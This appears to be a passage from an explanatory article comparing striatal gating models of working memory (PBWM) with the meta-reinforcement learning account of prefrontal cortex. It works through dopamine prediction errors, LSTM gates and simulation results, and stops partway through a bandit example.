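# Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system versus explicit striatal gating of working memory

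## Working memory, dopamine and the question in dispute

Working memory holds information for seconds to minutes so that it can guide behaviour. People use it, for example, to remember a telephone number between reading and dialling it. In primates it depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe in front of the motor areas. Its capacity is small, so what it stores matters a great deal, and animals and people can learn from reward what to store.

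Computational neuroscientists have offered two accounts of how this learning works. In one, the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, learns when to open gates that let items into and out of separate prefrontal stores. In the other, the chemical messenger dopamine slowly trains the whole prefrontal network until the network's ongoing activity amounts to a fast learning algorithm of its own. Both accounts borrow from artificial neural networks and are relevant to how learning procedures arise inside trained networks.

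### The prefrontal store

Researchers do not agree on a definition of working memory; a count from 2017 reached nine. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, use one from 1960, which defines it as holding goals and subgoals in mind while planning and carrying out complex behaviour. Most of the evidence that prefrontal cortex holds information in working memory comes from monkeys. In the oculomotor delayed response task, a monkey fixes its eyes on a central point while a light appears to one side and goes out. It must keep looking at the centre through a delay and then, when the central point disappears, look to where the light had been. It earns a reward only if it gets every step right. Nothing on the screen shows it where to look, so its brain has to hold the location through the delay. Since the early 1970s, physiologists have recorded prefrontal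 neurons that keep firing through such delays.

The usual explanation for persistent firing is mutual excitation. Once a group of interconnected neurons becomes active, its members keep one another going, and the group settles into an attractor, a state to which it returns after small disturbances. Cells in the deep part of the cortex's third layer seem well suited to this because they connect densely with one another and have many NMDA receptors, which prolong the excitation of cells that are already active. In 2013 M. Wang's group blocked the NMDA receptors on these cells in monkeys. The persistent firing stopped, and the animals did worse on a spatial working memory task. Blocking AMPA receptors, another excitatory type, did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than recordings alone, since a neuron could fire throughout a delay without storing anything. Other parts of the cortex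 can also sustain activity, but only for a few hundred milliseconds, and new stimuli quickly overwrite it.

Some recordings show steady firing across the delay, while others show activity that rises and falls, so the idea that an item stays unchanged in its place may be too simple.

### The loop through the basal ganglia

The prefrontal cortex sends signals to the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain. The striatum acts on the output nuclei of the basal ganglia, chiefly the substantia nigra pars reticulata, which act on the thalamus. The thalamus and cortex excite each other, which closes the loop. Many such loops run in parallel, each through its own area of frontal cortex.

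The working of the loop depends on a double negative. At rest the output nuclei fire continuously and hold the thalamus down. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Banishing the Homunculus*, trace what happens when striatal neurons intervene by either of two routes:

- **The direct, or "Go", pathway.** Go neurons inhibit the output nucleus, which then stops inhibiting the thalamus. Two inhibitions in a row add up to a release, and excitation can pass between thalamus and cortex.
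- **The indirect, or "NoGo", pathway.** NoGo neurons inhibit the external segment of the globus pallidus, which otherwise restrains the output nucleus. With that restraint gone, the output nucleus presses harder on the thalamus. Three inhibitions in a row add up to a block.

The subthalamic nucleus excites the output nucleus, which adds a background NoGo signal. Dopamine excites striatal Go cells through D1 receptors and inhibits NoGo cells through D2 receptors, so a burst of dopamine shifts the balance towards Go.

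Neuroscientists worked most of this out for movement. In that account, the frontal cortex prepares an action and the basal ganglia control when it can go ahead, which Frank, Loughry and O'Reilly describe as "releasing the brakes" in *Interactions between frontal cortex and basal ganglia in working memory* (2001). The release permits activity in the cortex but does not supply its content. The three proposed that the same circuit, in loops through prefrontal cortex, controls what enters memory. Anatomy alone cannot establish this, but the proposal fits an older observation, cited in *The active construction of the visual world*, that damage to the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum, can impair tasks in which an animal has to retain something over a delay.

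### Dopamine and the prediction error

A small population of neurons in the midbrain releases dopamine into the striatum and the frontal cortex. Most theories of reward learning take its brief bursts and dips, known as phasic dopamine, to signal a reward prediction error. The usual form of that error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the animal is leaving, s′ is the one it enters, and r is the reward it receives on the way. V(s), the value of s, is the total future reward the animal expects from there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is the reward received plus the discounted value of s′, minus the value of s.

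Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable moments and is always followed by a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9 and let every value start at 0. The first juice is unexpected, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The animal then raises the value of the tone by a fraction of δ, called the learning rate; at a rate of 0.1, V(tone) goes from 0 to 0.1. After many pairings V(tone) is close to 1, and the juice now produces δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error now occurs at the onset of the tone, where δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 if the unpredictable wait before it has a value of about 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice after the tone, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

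Dopamine neurons behave much like this. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported that their firing followed the difference between expected and actual value, and that the response shifted from the reward to the events that predict it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) treats this finding as the foundation of the theory. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, a reward that arrives early excites the neurons, while a late one produces a dip at the expected moment and a burst when it finally comes. Artificially stimulating dopamine neurons can also drive learning, so the signal is more than a by-product.

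Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) argue in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* that some predictions of the formula do not fit the data, and that models built on it have assumed a fixed internal clock for every stimulus, which could not scale. Jensen notes that dopamine neurons also respond to salience and movement. These objections do little to favour one account of working memory over the other, because both assume that some kind of reward prediction error drives learning.

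An error signal is useful only if something changes in response to it. In actor-critic learning the same δ trains two components. The critic estimates values and corrects them as in the example:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The actor holds a policy π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s, which depends on adjustable parameters θ. After each action it changes them by

θ ← θ + βδ · ∂ log π(a|s)/∂θ

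where α and β are learning rates. In words, if things went better than the critic expected, the actor makes the action it has just taken more likely, and if they went worse, less likely. Say that the juice follows the tone only when the animal turns left. An early, accidental left turn gives δ = 1, which raises the value of the tone and strengthens the left turn together. A right turn, once the animal has come to expect juice, gives a negative δ and weakens itself.

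Without a critic, a learner could wait until the end of an episode and reinforce every action by the total reward. This method is unbiased but noisy, because much of the total has nothing to do with any particular action. Comparing each step with the critic's estimate removes much of the noise but adds some bias while the estimates are still wrong. Jensen points to many studies that have found something similar in the basal ganglia, with the dorsal striatum as actor and the ventral striatum as critic. The same calculation could also apply when the action is opening a gate into memory rather than making a movement.

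### Weights, activity and the LSTM unit

A neural network has weights, the strengths of its connections, and activity, the momentary state of its units. Training normally changes the weights a little at a time, while activity changes at every step. In a recurrent network the activity also feeds back into itself:

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

The vector hₜ is the activity at step t, xₜ is the input, W and U are matrices of weights, b is a constant offset, and tanh maps the result into the range from −1 to 1. Because hₜ depends on hₜ₋₁, the current activity depends partly on earlier inputs.

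This makes it possible for a network to learn without any change to its weights. Take a single unit, leave out the tanh, and feed it the reward r on each trial:

hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + 0.1rₜ

Starting from 0, a reward of 1 brings h to 0.1, a second brings it to 0.19, and a trial without reward lowers it to 0.171. The unit's activity is therefore a running estimate of expected reward. It follows the same rule as the critic in a task where each trial stands alone, V ← V + 0.1(r − V), but the weights, 0.9 and 0.1, stay fixed. It would be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the synapses had changed or only the firing.

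Plain recurrent networks are poor at holding information for long. To keep a value unchanged they must learn weights that copy it almost exactly from each step to the next, and small errors accumulate. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, or LSTM, to get round this. An LSTM unit has an internal cell whose content carries over by default, and three gates that control it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), whose model of prefrontal cortex uses such units, give the standard equations, here with the superscripts only marking which weights belong to which gate:

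- Input gate: iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Uⁱhₜ₋₁ + bⁱ)
- Maintenance gate: fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Uᶠhₜ₋₁ + bᶠ)
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Uᵒhₜ₋₁ + bᵒ)
- Cell: cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ tanh(Wᶜxₜ + Uᶜhₜ₋₁ + bᶜ)
- Output: hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies element by element, so each gate sets the fraction of a signal that passes through. The input gate i controls how much new material enters the cell, the maintenance gate f controls how much of the old content remains, and the output gate controls how much of the content reaches the rest of the network. Engineers usually call f the forget gate, although a high value means "keep". With f at 1 and i at 0, the cell keeps its content indefinitely, and with f at 0 and i at 1, new material replaces it in a single step. When f is between 0 and 1, the old content fades over time. At f = 0.99 and with no new input,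 only about 37 per cent of it remains after a hundred steps. Each gate computes its setting from the current input and the network's previous output, using weights that training adjusts.

### When to update and when to protect

The gates address a problem that any working memory faces: it must take in important new information immediately but keep what it already holds when distractions arrive. No fixed setting does both well, because strong inputs and weak self-excitation make the memory easy to update but fragile, while the opposite arrangement makes it stable but slow to update.

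In the 1-2-AX task, a person watches a stream of characters and presses the left key for each one, unless it completes a target pair, which calls for the right key. If the last digit was a 1, the target is an A followed by an X. If it was a 2, the target is a B followed by a Y. Any other characters are irrelevant. The person has to hold the digit in working memory while repeatedly replacing the letter, so a single gate for all of working memory would fail. This was a weakness of early proposals that dopamine itself was the gate. Dopamine reaches prefrontal cortex so broadly that it could hardly update the letter without also affecting the digit, whereas the parallel loops through the basal ganglia could in principle control the two separately.

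The brain must also learn when to open which gate. Storing the 1 leads to reward only later, when an A and an X arrive and the right-hand key is correct. Older theories often left such decisions to an unexplained "central executive", a little person in the head who knows what to remember. The title of *Banishing the Homunculus* refers to this little person, and both accounts try to replace it with learning from reward.

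The gating account treats opening a gate as an action. Its main computational form is the prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia working memory model (PBWM), which O'Reilly and Frank set out in *Making working memory work* (2006). In this model, the striatum selects which prefrontal store to update, and dopamine reinforces good selections much as it reinforces movements.

In the meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) account, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018, a recurrent network receives its own recent actions and rewards as input. Dopamine adjusts the network's weights over many related tasks. Through this training, the network develops a second learning procedure, carried out in its activity, that adapts to a new task while the weights stay fixed.

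The two theories overlap and could both be true, since a brain could gate its memory through the striatum and run a learned algorithm on what it stores. The network that Wang and colleagues call prefrontal includes the striatum and the thalamus, and dopamine trains its striatal connections too. Its LSTM units have gates, and LSTM networks originally inspired the striatal gating theory. Wang and colleagues hold that meta-RL needs only recurrence and no particular gating mechanism, but they also consider a version with a more detailed cortico-striatal loop a worthwhile next step.

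## The gating account: the striatum selects what enters memory

From 2001, Michael Frank, Randall O'Reilly and Thomas Hazy developed the idea that the brain learns to open a gate to working memory the same way it learns to make a movement. David Badre and Frank later extended the idea to nested rules, in which one rule determines which other rule applies.

The loops between the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia have the same form in areas that plan movements and in areas that hold goals. Based on this similarity, Hazy and colleagues suggest in *Banishing the Homunculus* that working memory may be an evolutionary extension of the mechanisms that coordinate complex movement. If so, the learning theory that already explains movement is enough to explain working memory too. The prefrontal cortex matures slowly, which gives a child years to learn what is worth storing.

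Some cognitive psychologists reached a similar view from behaviour alone. John Anderson and colleagues' ACT-R model treats thinking as steps that pass through a central bottleneck one at a time, each taking at least 50 milliseconds. In their review of working memory models, Hazy and colleagues note that the circuit through the basal ganglia has a natural rhythm with about the same period. One matching number is weak support, but the two groups had very different starting points.

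### From stimulus to store

PBWM divides the prefrontal cortex into stripes, clusters of neurons that the basal ganglia can update separately. The idea comes from studies of monkeys, in which anatomists have found patches of prefrontal neurons with dense connections inside each patch and sparse, mostly inhibitory connections between patches. Each stripe has its own Go and NoGo units in the model's striatum.

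Suppose a red bar appears on a screen. Its colour activates the superficial layers of every stripe, but this activity fades when the bar disappears, so the colour is not yet stored. The Go and NoGo units of each stripe receive signals about the bar and about what the prefrontal cortex already holds. If NoGo activity is stronger, the stripe keeps its old content. If Go activity is stronger, the direct pathway releases that stripe's part of the thalamus from inhibition, and the resulting excitation switches on long-lasting currents in the stripe's deep layers. Together with the mutual excitation of neighbouring cells, those currents keep the colour active after the gate has closed. Later bars excite the superficial layers without disturbing the stored colour.

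The two-layer scheme simplifies the cortex, since the layer 3 cells that seem best suited to holding an item lie well above the deepest layers, which send signals out of the cortex.

A pair of equations captures the main point. Let x(t) be the pattern that the stimulus produces at step t, and mₖ(t) the content of stripe k:

Gₖ(t) = 1 if Goₖ(t) > NoGoₖ(t), and 0 otherwise

mₖ(t) = Gₖ(t) · x(t) + (1 − Gₖ(t)) · mₖ(t − 1)

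The new pattern replaces the old one if G is 1, and the old one stays if G is 0. This is close to an LSTM cell in which a single switch serves as both the input gate and the maintenance gate. Each memory unit in an LSTM usually has its own gates, but Hazy and colleagues conclude that large groups of cortical cells must share one, because the output nuclei of the basal ganglia contain orders of magnitude fewer neurons than the frontal cortex.

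Later versions of the model add output gates, which control reading from memory. Several stripes may hold items at once, but the task usually requires only one. Another set of Go and NoGo units competes for each stripe, and if Go wins, the stripe's content passes to the layers that produce a response. The other items stay in memory without affecting the response.

### Learning when to open a gate

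A gate may open many steps before the reward that justifies opening it, so the model needs some way to connect the two. Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, use a tag on each synapse in the striatum that records its part in recent gating choices. When dopamine rises or falls, it changes the tagged synapses. For one input to the striatum, with activity s, and one stripe, a simplified form of the rule is

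e(t) = λ · e(t − 1) + G(t) · s(t)

If δ > 0: w(Go) ← w(Go) + α₊ · δ · e

If δ < 0: w(NoGo) ← w(NoGo) + α₋ · |δ| · e

The tag e appears when the gate opens while the input is active, and fades by the factor λ at each step. The weights w(Go) and w(NoGo) connect the input to the stripe's Go and NoGo units, and α₊ and α₋ are learning rates. δ is the prediction error without its term for future reward.

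Suppose a stripe has a Go weight of 0.5 and a NoGo weight of 0.4 for the digit 1. When a 1 appears, the gate opens because Go is stronger, and the tag is set to 1. With λ at 0.8, the tag fades to 0.64 two steps later. If a correct response then brings a reward of 1 when the network expected 0.5, δ = 0.5, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the Go weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.032. If the response is wrong and brings no reward, δ = −0.5 and the NoGo weight rises by the same amount. The rule strengthens or weakens a choice without information about what the right choice would have been, and it changes weights only in stripes whose gates opened.

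O'Reilly and Frank's original 2006 model handled the delay differently. Its critic learned which prefrontal contents predict reward, so dopamine could respond soon after something useful entered a stripe and strengthen the gate that let it in.

In Soni and Frank's version of PBWM, reward trains only the gates. The connections that turn a stored pattern into a response learn from the correct answer, which the simulation supplies after each trial. The model therefore explains how a learner might use reward to discover what to remember, but it relies on more informative feedback to learn how to respond.

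### Nine symbols in the 1-2-AX task

The 1-2-AX task shows how separate gates operate as symbols arrive. An X after an A is a target if the last digit was 1, and a Y after a B is a target if it was 2. A network that has learned the task could use two stripes, one that opens only for the digits 1 and 2 and another that opens for A, B, X and Y. When a letter arrives, the network chooses which key to press based on that letter and what the two stripes already hold, and then stores the letter in the second stripe.

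| Symbol | Gate that opens | Digit stripe afterwards | Letter stripe afterwards | Correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | digit | 1 | empty | left |
| C | none | 1 | empty | left |
| A | letter | 1 | A | left |
| X | letter | 1 | X | right |
| 2 | digit | 2 | X | left |
| A | letter | 2 | A | left |
| X | letter | 2 | X | left |
| B | letter | 2 | B | left |
| Y | letter | 2 | Y | right |

The pair A, X occurs twice and requires a different key each time. On the seventh symbol the letter stripe holds A, as it did on the fourth, and the network presses left only because the other stripe holds 2. Storing the digit is useful because it changes how the network treats later letters. Hazy and colleagues count this influence on other processing as a requirement of working memory, separate from holding and updating information.

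The model starts with no stripe reserved for digits, and early in training its gates open more or less at random. Suppose the 1 enters one stripe, the A enters another, and the network then presses the right key at the X. Dopamine strengthens both openings. It also strengthens any useless opening, such as one that let the C into a third stripe, but over many sequences that opening accompanies errors about as often as successes. Letting the C overwrite the 1 does worse, because the network then cannot tell which pair is the target. The network learns the useful policy slowly, because it takes many trials to distinguish a choice that caused a reward from one that merely preceded it.

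### How it compares with networks that learn by backpropagation

In 2006, O'Reilly and Frank compared PBWM with three networks that learn by backpropagation, the standard machine learning method, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The three were an LSTM, a simple recurrent network, which copies its previous activity back in as an extra input but traces errors back only one step, and a recurrent network that traces errors back over many steps. Besides the 1-2-AX task, the networks had to learn two others. In the store-ignore-recall task, a signal indicates which items to keep in two independent stores and when to report them. In a simplified phonological loop task, the networks receive a short string of speech sounds and repeat it in order. This task also tests generalization, since a network that has learned to repeat strings should be able to repeat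 a new one.

O'Reilly and Frank concluded that PBWM compared favourably with the other three, which is best read as a claim of parity. Backpropagation over many time steps requires a network to keep a record of its past states and send precise errors back through them, and nobody has found a convincing way for the brain to do this. Each gate in PBWM needs only its own recent activity and a broadcast dopamine signal, so PBWM does not have to beat an LSTM to make the gating account plausible.

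Outside the psychology laboratory, networks with LSTM units have succeeded on much larger problems than models with coarse, dopamine-controlled gates, such as PBWM. Hazy and colleagues credit PBWM with simulating the card-sorting test that neurologists use to detect frontal damage, the Stroop task of naming the ink colour of a printed colour word, and several tests of task switching and updating. They also list OpenAI Five, a system with LSTM units that beat tournament-level human teams at the video game Dota 2.

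### Addresses and contents

The striatum can open a gate based on an item's role, regardless of the item itself. If it learns "when a verb arrives, open the second stripe", the rule applies equally to familiar and new verbs. This is role-addressable memory, which proponents of the gating account regard as one of the main advantages of separating the control of memory from its contents.

However, the rest of the network must still decode what the second stripe holds. If the word "girl" has never been in the stripe for agents, the connections leading out of that stripe have never learned to decode it, even if those from the stripe for patients (the people or things acted upon) decode it well. Storing each role separately therefore keeps what the network learns about a word in one role from carrying over to another.

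Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013), in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, avoid this problem by adding a layer of memory. Their network has one set of stripes for words and another for roles. Each role stripe holds the address of a word stripe, like a pointer in a computer program. When the network reads "Bob ate steak" and reaches "ate", it stores the word in, say, word stripe 2, and the verb stripe records "2". When the network is later asked for the verb, the verb stripe releases its address, which drives the Go units that open the output gate of word stripe 2. Any role can point to any word stripe, so what the network learns about reading "ate" from stripe 2 applies to every role.

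The test used ten words, any of which could be agent, verb or patient, giving 1,000 possible sentences. Kriete and colleagues trained each network on 200 of them until it answered 95 per cent correctly, then tested it on new sentences. In the easiest test, every word had appeared in every role during training, and only the combinations were new. Another test combined words that had never occurred in the same training sentence. Many networks wrongly learn from such gaps that the words cannot occur together. In the hardest test, the patients were two words that had never had that role in training.

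Kriete and colleagues tested the pointer network, two simpler forms of PBWM, one with output gates and one without, and a standard network of a kind psychologists had used to model language. They used 15 word stripes because that number suited the simplest form of PBWM best, so the choice did not favour the pointer network. The pointer network learned to place words correctly even in roles they had never filled during training.

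This improves on a fixed store for each role, but the novelty was limited. The two withheld words had appeared as agents and verbs, so the network had already learned to store and report them and only had to use a familiar word at a familiar address for a new purpose. Kriete and colleagues acknowledge that their pointers can refer only to locations the network has used before, that those locations can hold only what it has learned to represent, and that pointers cannot nest to arbitrary depth. They see these restrictions as a strength of the model because people are also less systematic than a computer program.

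### How much the modeller supplies

One objection is that the modellers built the solution into the networks. They divided the memory into stripes, gave each stripe its own gate, and in the 2013 model set aside separate areas for addresses and words. That model also makes a stripe that has just stored a word unlikely to store another immediately, which helps to spread a sentence over several stripes. Most importantly, the inputs are labelled. The sentence network receives each word's role on a separate set of units, whereas people listening to speech receive no such labels. If a network starts with suitable compartments and a signal indicating what belongs in each, it is unclear how much of the solution it has learned.

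Part of the reply is that the built-in structure comes from anatomy. Real brains have patches of densely connected cells and parallel loops through the basal ganglia, so a model of the brain ought to include them. In the models from Frank and O'Reilly's group, the network also has to learn its own policy, including which stripe should hold verbs and whether to store a given symbol. The same architecture learns different policies when it is trained differently. On this view, the built-in structure is a useful bias, and Hazy and colleagues suggest that it helps explain how people carry skills over to new tasks.

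The complaint has more force when a rival model needs no such structure. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut showed in 2004 and 2006 that recurrent networks without gates could learn to carry out everyday routines and to reproduce lists just presented to them. Hazy and colleagues reply that these networks took hundreds of thousands of trials to train and modelled highly practised behaviour, which does not call on deliberate control. They propose that gating applies to novel or demanding tasks, such as planning a move in chess, where a goal must be maintained through a long series of smaller steps.

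The division is reasonable but unproven. Hazy and colleagues ask whether the brain might use only one of the two mechanisms for everything, and leave the question to experiment. They also raise a problem for their own proposed wiring. The basal ganglia project most densely to the parts of the thalamus whose fibres end near the cortical surface, where they can influence the cells that send signals out of the cortex. A different thalamic nucleus, the mediodorsal, projects to the middle layers, where the storing cells lie, and it may control storage with little help from the basal ganglia. In that case the striatum would mainly select what leaves working memory. It could still affect storage indirectly, since one frontal area may take in what another releases, but the first step of the account would have to be revised.

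### Four colours and two stripes

Hand-built gates also create a practical problem, because each additional gate adds ways to make errors and a single reward signal has to correct them all. Soni and Frank examined this in the colour-recall task, which psychologists use to measure how much people can hold in mind. A person sees several bars of different colours and angles. After a delay, one of the angles reappears in grey, and the person picks the matching colour from a colour wheel. Because the wheel is continuous, the task measures how precise a memory is as well as whether it has survived.

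Psychologists have long disagreed about why people recall bars poorly when there are many of them. In slot theories, memory holds about four items and people guess about the rest. Resource theories assume that all items are stored but share a fixed amount of precision, so each is remembered less precisely as the number of items grows. PBWM looks like a slot theory, with stripes as the slots. Earlier versions could not address the question because they used only discrete symbols.

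Soni and Frank presented the bars one at a time, in sets of two, three or four. Each bar's angle served as the address and its colour as the content. In the simplest network, one stripe received each colour as it appeared. The other received it through an additional layer that also got feedback from the colours already in memory. If the new colour was close to a stored one, the activity in this layer settled somewhere between the two, and opening the gate replaced the stored colour with the blend. If the colours were far apart, the layer passed on the new one almost unchanged. Blending two similar colours, which psychologists call chunking, saves space but loses some precision. The network had to learn from reward when to use the blending stripe. A control network had two ordinary stripes. Soni and Frank trained each network for 50,000 trials and averaged the results over at least 80 networks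 with different random starting weights.

With two bars the networks did about equally well, though the control was slightly more precise. With three or four, the chunking network guessed less and was exactly right more often. It recalled a red bar better than the control did when the other two bars were similar greens, because the greens could share a stripe. This advantage disappeared when the other colours were far apart. With training, the gates came to use the ordinary stripe slightly more often for two bars and the blending stripe more often for larger sets. So a system with fixed slots can behave like one with a shared resource if it learns to put more than one item into a slot.

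### Why extra stripes made things worse

A shortage of stripes does not fully explain the control networks' errors. Soni and Frank gave control networks four stripes for four bars, enough in principle to store every colour exactly, but a chunking network with the same number still did better. They also compared a control network with eight stripes to a chunking network with two. The larger network guessed slightly less, but it was no more often exactly right, and it made more errors of moderate size, up to about 30 degrees round the colour wheel.

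The cause was its output gates. At recall the eight-stripe network opened 2.53 stripes on average, against 1.08 for the two-stripe networks, so its answers mixed the right colour with others. Training had encouraged this because, whenever the mixture came close enough to earn a reward, dopamine strengthened every gate that had opened, including those that had added only wrong colours. Two stripes allow four combinations of open and closed gates at each step, while eight allow 256, and the network has to learn which to use from a single reward signal at the end of the trial.

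The eight-stripe network gave no answer on about 12 per cent of trials, compared with about 24 per cent for the smaller chunking network. Soni and Frank left these trials out of their detailed comparison, so the finding that the chunking network was more precise covers only the trials each network answered.

Soni and Frank offer a formula for the difficulty. Suppose a network has n stripes and must store N items, and it places and reads them at random. The chance that the first item survives and that the network then reads it from the right stripe is

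P = (n − 1)ᴺ⁻¹ / nᴺ

Each later item has to miss the first one's stripe, with probability (n − 1)/n, and the network then has to pick that stripe, with probability 1/n. Soni and Frank say that the chance falls as stripes are added, but this holds only once there are at least as many stripes as items. For four items, the formula gives 6 per cent with two stripes, 11 per cent with four and 8 per cent with eight. A network is thus more likely to succeed by chance with four stripes than with two, so the formula cannot explain why four-stripe networks had trouble with four bars. The indiscriminate strengthening of gates explains this trouble better, and the readings from several stripes at once support that explanation directly.

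Punishment spreads in the same way as reward. If a control network stores two bars correctly and the question concerns a third, it has to guess and usually gets no reward. The drop in dopamine then strengthens the NoGo weights behind two good choices. In the earlier example, four errors of the same size would raise the NoGo weight for the digit 1 from 0.4 to 0.528, above the Go weight of 0.5, and the gate would stop opening for a symbol that the network needs. Soni and Frank saw this on a larger scale. When there were more bars than stripes, the control networks left stripes empty more often, so they held less than they had room for.

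Learning therefore depends on the balance between dopamine bursts and dips. Soni and Frank varied how strongly each affected learning, which amounts to changing α₊ and α₋ in the simplified rule. With two bars, networks did best when the effects were equal, but with three or four, where rewards were rarer, they did best when bursts had a somewhat stronger effect than dips. When dips had a much stronger effect, even the chunking network stopped using both its stripes. Soni and Frank suggest that a similar imbalance could contribute to the working memory problems of people with Parkinson's disease, schizophrenia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, who might have normal storage but use it badly. This hypothesis comes from simulations and has no patient data to support it yet.

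Soni and Frank propose chunking as a way to ease the difficulty of learning many gates. A stripe that stores several similar items is used more often, so it is rewarded more often, and the network has fewer separate choices to learn. They suggest that this difficulty also explains why human working memory is small. The prefrontal cortex has far more stripes than the three or four items people can usually hold, so a shortage of neurons is an unlikely reason, and a learner may do better by using a few stores well. The idea is attractive, but the networks had only two, four or eight stripes, so it is uncertain whether the result applies to the brain.

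The amount of training the networks need is a harder problem for the account. People can do the colour task after a few sentences of instruction, while each network needed 50,000 trials. Soni and Frank reply that people learn a general gating policy in childhood and only have to adjust it for a new task. Their simulations do not test this, because every network started from random weights and learned the task at a single set size.

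## The meta-RL account: a network trained by dopamine learns by itself

People come to a new task with years of practice on similar ones. Soni and Frank used that practice to explain why people learn the colour task so quickly, but left it out of their simulations. In the meta-RL account, which Wang, Kurth-Nelson and six colleagues at DeepMind published in 2018, that practice explains most of the fast learning.

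Two sets of findings prompted the theory. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex encode an animal's recent choices and rewards and combine them into a running estimate of what each option is worth. These are steps in reinforcement learning, so the brain seems to have two systems for it, one in prefrontal activity and one that works through dopamine and synapses. An earlier proposal was that dopamine drives model-free learning, which repeats whatever has been rewarded, while the prefrontal cortex does model-based learning, which predicts the outcome of an action from knowledge of how the task works. But several experiments then found that dopamine signals also reflect the structure of the task, which a purely model-free system would ignore.

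### Three premises and what follows from them

Wang and Kurth-Nelson start from three premises, all taken from earlier research. First, the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus that connect to it form one recurrent network, whose inputs include the animal's own recent actions and rewards as well as what it perceives. Second, dopamine carries a reward prediction error and adjusts the weights of this network, including those in the striatum, by model-free learning. Third, animals face a stream of related tasks.

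None of these premises includes a fast learning procedure, but one can arise from them. If a monkey chooses between two levers every day and the left one always gives more reward, dopamine strengthens the tendency to press it, and the monkey needs no memory. If the better lever instead changes at random each morning, a fixed preference for either lever yields only the average reward. To do better, the monkey has to base each choice on what happened earlier that day, and a recurrent network that receives its own actions and rewards as input can do this. Whenever the network's weights happen to make its activity respond to reward in a useful way, the monkey gets more reward than expected, and dopamine strengthens those weights. After many days, the network turns each morning's first few outcomes into a preference for the better lever. Its weights now implement a learning procedure, although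 dopamine signalled only whether outcomes were better or worse than expected.

The argument needs all three premises. A network without recurrence could not carry an outcome from one trial to the next, and a network trained on only one task would gain nothing by carrying it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested the need for reward as an input in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, an earlier and mainly computational study. They trained networks to choose between two options with different reward probabilities, but did not give the networks the last reward as an input. The networks performed at chance even on the easiest version, although reward was still adjusting their weights.

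These conditions may also explain why the effect would arise in the prefrontal loop but not in every loop through the basal ganglia. Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggest that other loops, such as the one for movement, may lack information about recent actions and rewards or may be unable to hold it long enough.

### Inputs, outputs and the training objective

In most of the simulations, 48 fully interconnected LSTM units model the prefrontal network. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. It needs the previous action as input because it outputs only action probabilities, from which the action is sampled at random.

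The network has two kinds of output. One is V, its estimate of future reward. The other is a number z(a) for each available action, and a formula known as softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b

Training proceeds in episodes. At the start of each, the experimenter draws a task from a distribution D, a collection of related tasks with a probability for each, and resets the network's activity. The task stays in force until the episode ends. At step t the network's choice can depend on everything that has happened since the reset:

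x₁, a₁, r₁, x₂, a₂, r₂, …, xₜ

Here x is an observation, a an action and r a reward. Training looks for the weights θ that give the highest value of

J(θ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

where n is the number of steps in an episode and E is the average over tasks from D and over the network's random choices. Because J is an average over tasks, weights that suit only one of them score badly.

The learning rule is a version of the actor-critic method, with a prediction error that looks k steps ahead:

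δₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

The weights change in proportion to

δₜ · ∂log π(aₜ)/∂θ + βᵥ · δₜ · ∂V(sₜ)/∂θ + βₑ · ∂H/∂θ

The terms with log π and V are the usual updates for the actor and the critic. H is the entropy of the choices, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is large when the network spreads its choices evenly. Including this term stops the network from settling on one action too early. Wang and Kurth-Nelson usually set the learning rate to 0.0007, γ to 0.9 and both β values to 0.05.

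The simulations calculated the derivatives by backpropagation through 100 to 300 time steps. It is unclear how the brain could do this, so the simulations show what the prefrontal network could become if dopamine trained it about as well as backpropagation does.

After training, the experimenters freeze the weights and give the network new episodes. Any improvement within an episode must then come from its activity.

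### Two arms and one belief

The simplest tasks of this kind are bandits, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses between arms that pay off with fixed but unknown probabilities. Suppose one arm pays with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, and a coin toss at the start of each episode decides which is on the left.

Everything the player needs to remember fits into one number. Let b be the probability that the left arm is the better one, given all the outcomes so far. At the start b is 0.5. If the player chooses left and wins, Bayes' rule gives

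b′ = 0.75b / (0.75b + 0.25(1 − b))

which is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. A second win on the left raises b to 0.5625/0.625 = 0.9. If the second pull fails instead, 0.25 and 0.75 change places in the formula, and b returns to 0.1875/0.375 = 0.5. One win and one failure on the same arm cancel out.

A single recurrent unit can keep track of this belief. Let its activity h be the logarithm of the odds, b/(1 − b). Each outcome either triples the odds or divides them by three, so the unit only has to add or subtract log 3, which is about 1.10:

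hₜ = 1 · hₜ₋₁ + 1.10 · eₜ

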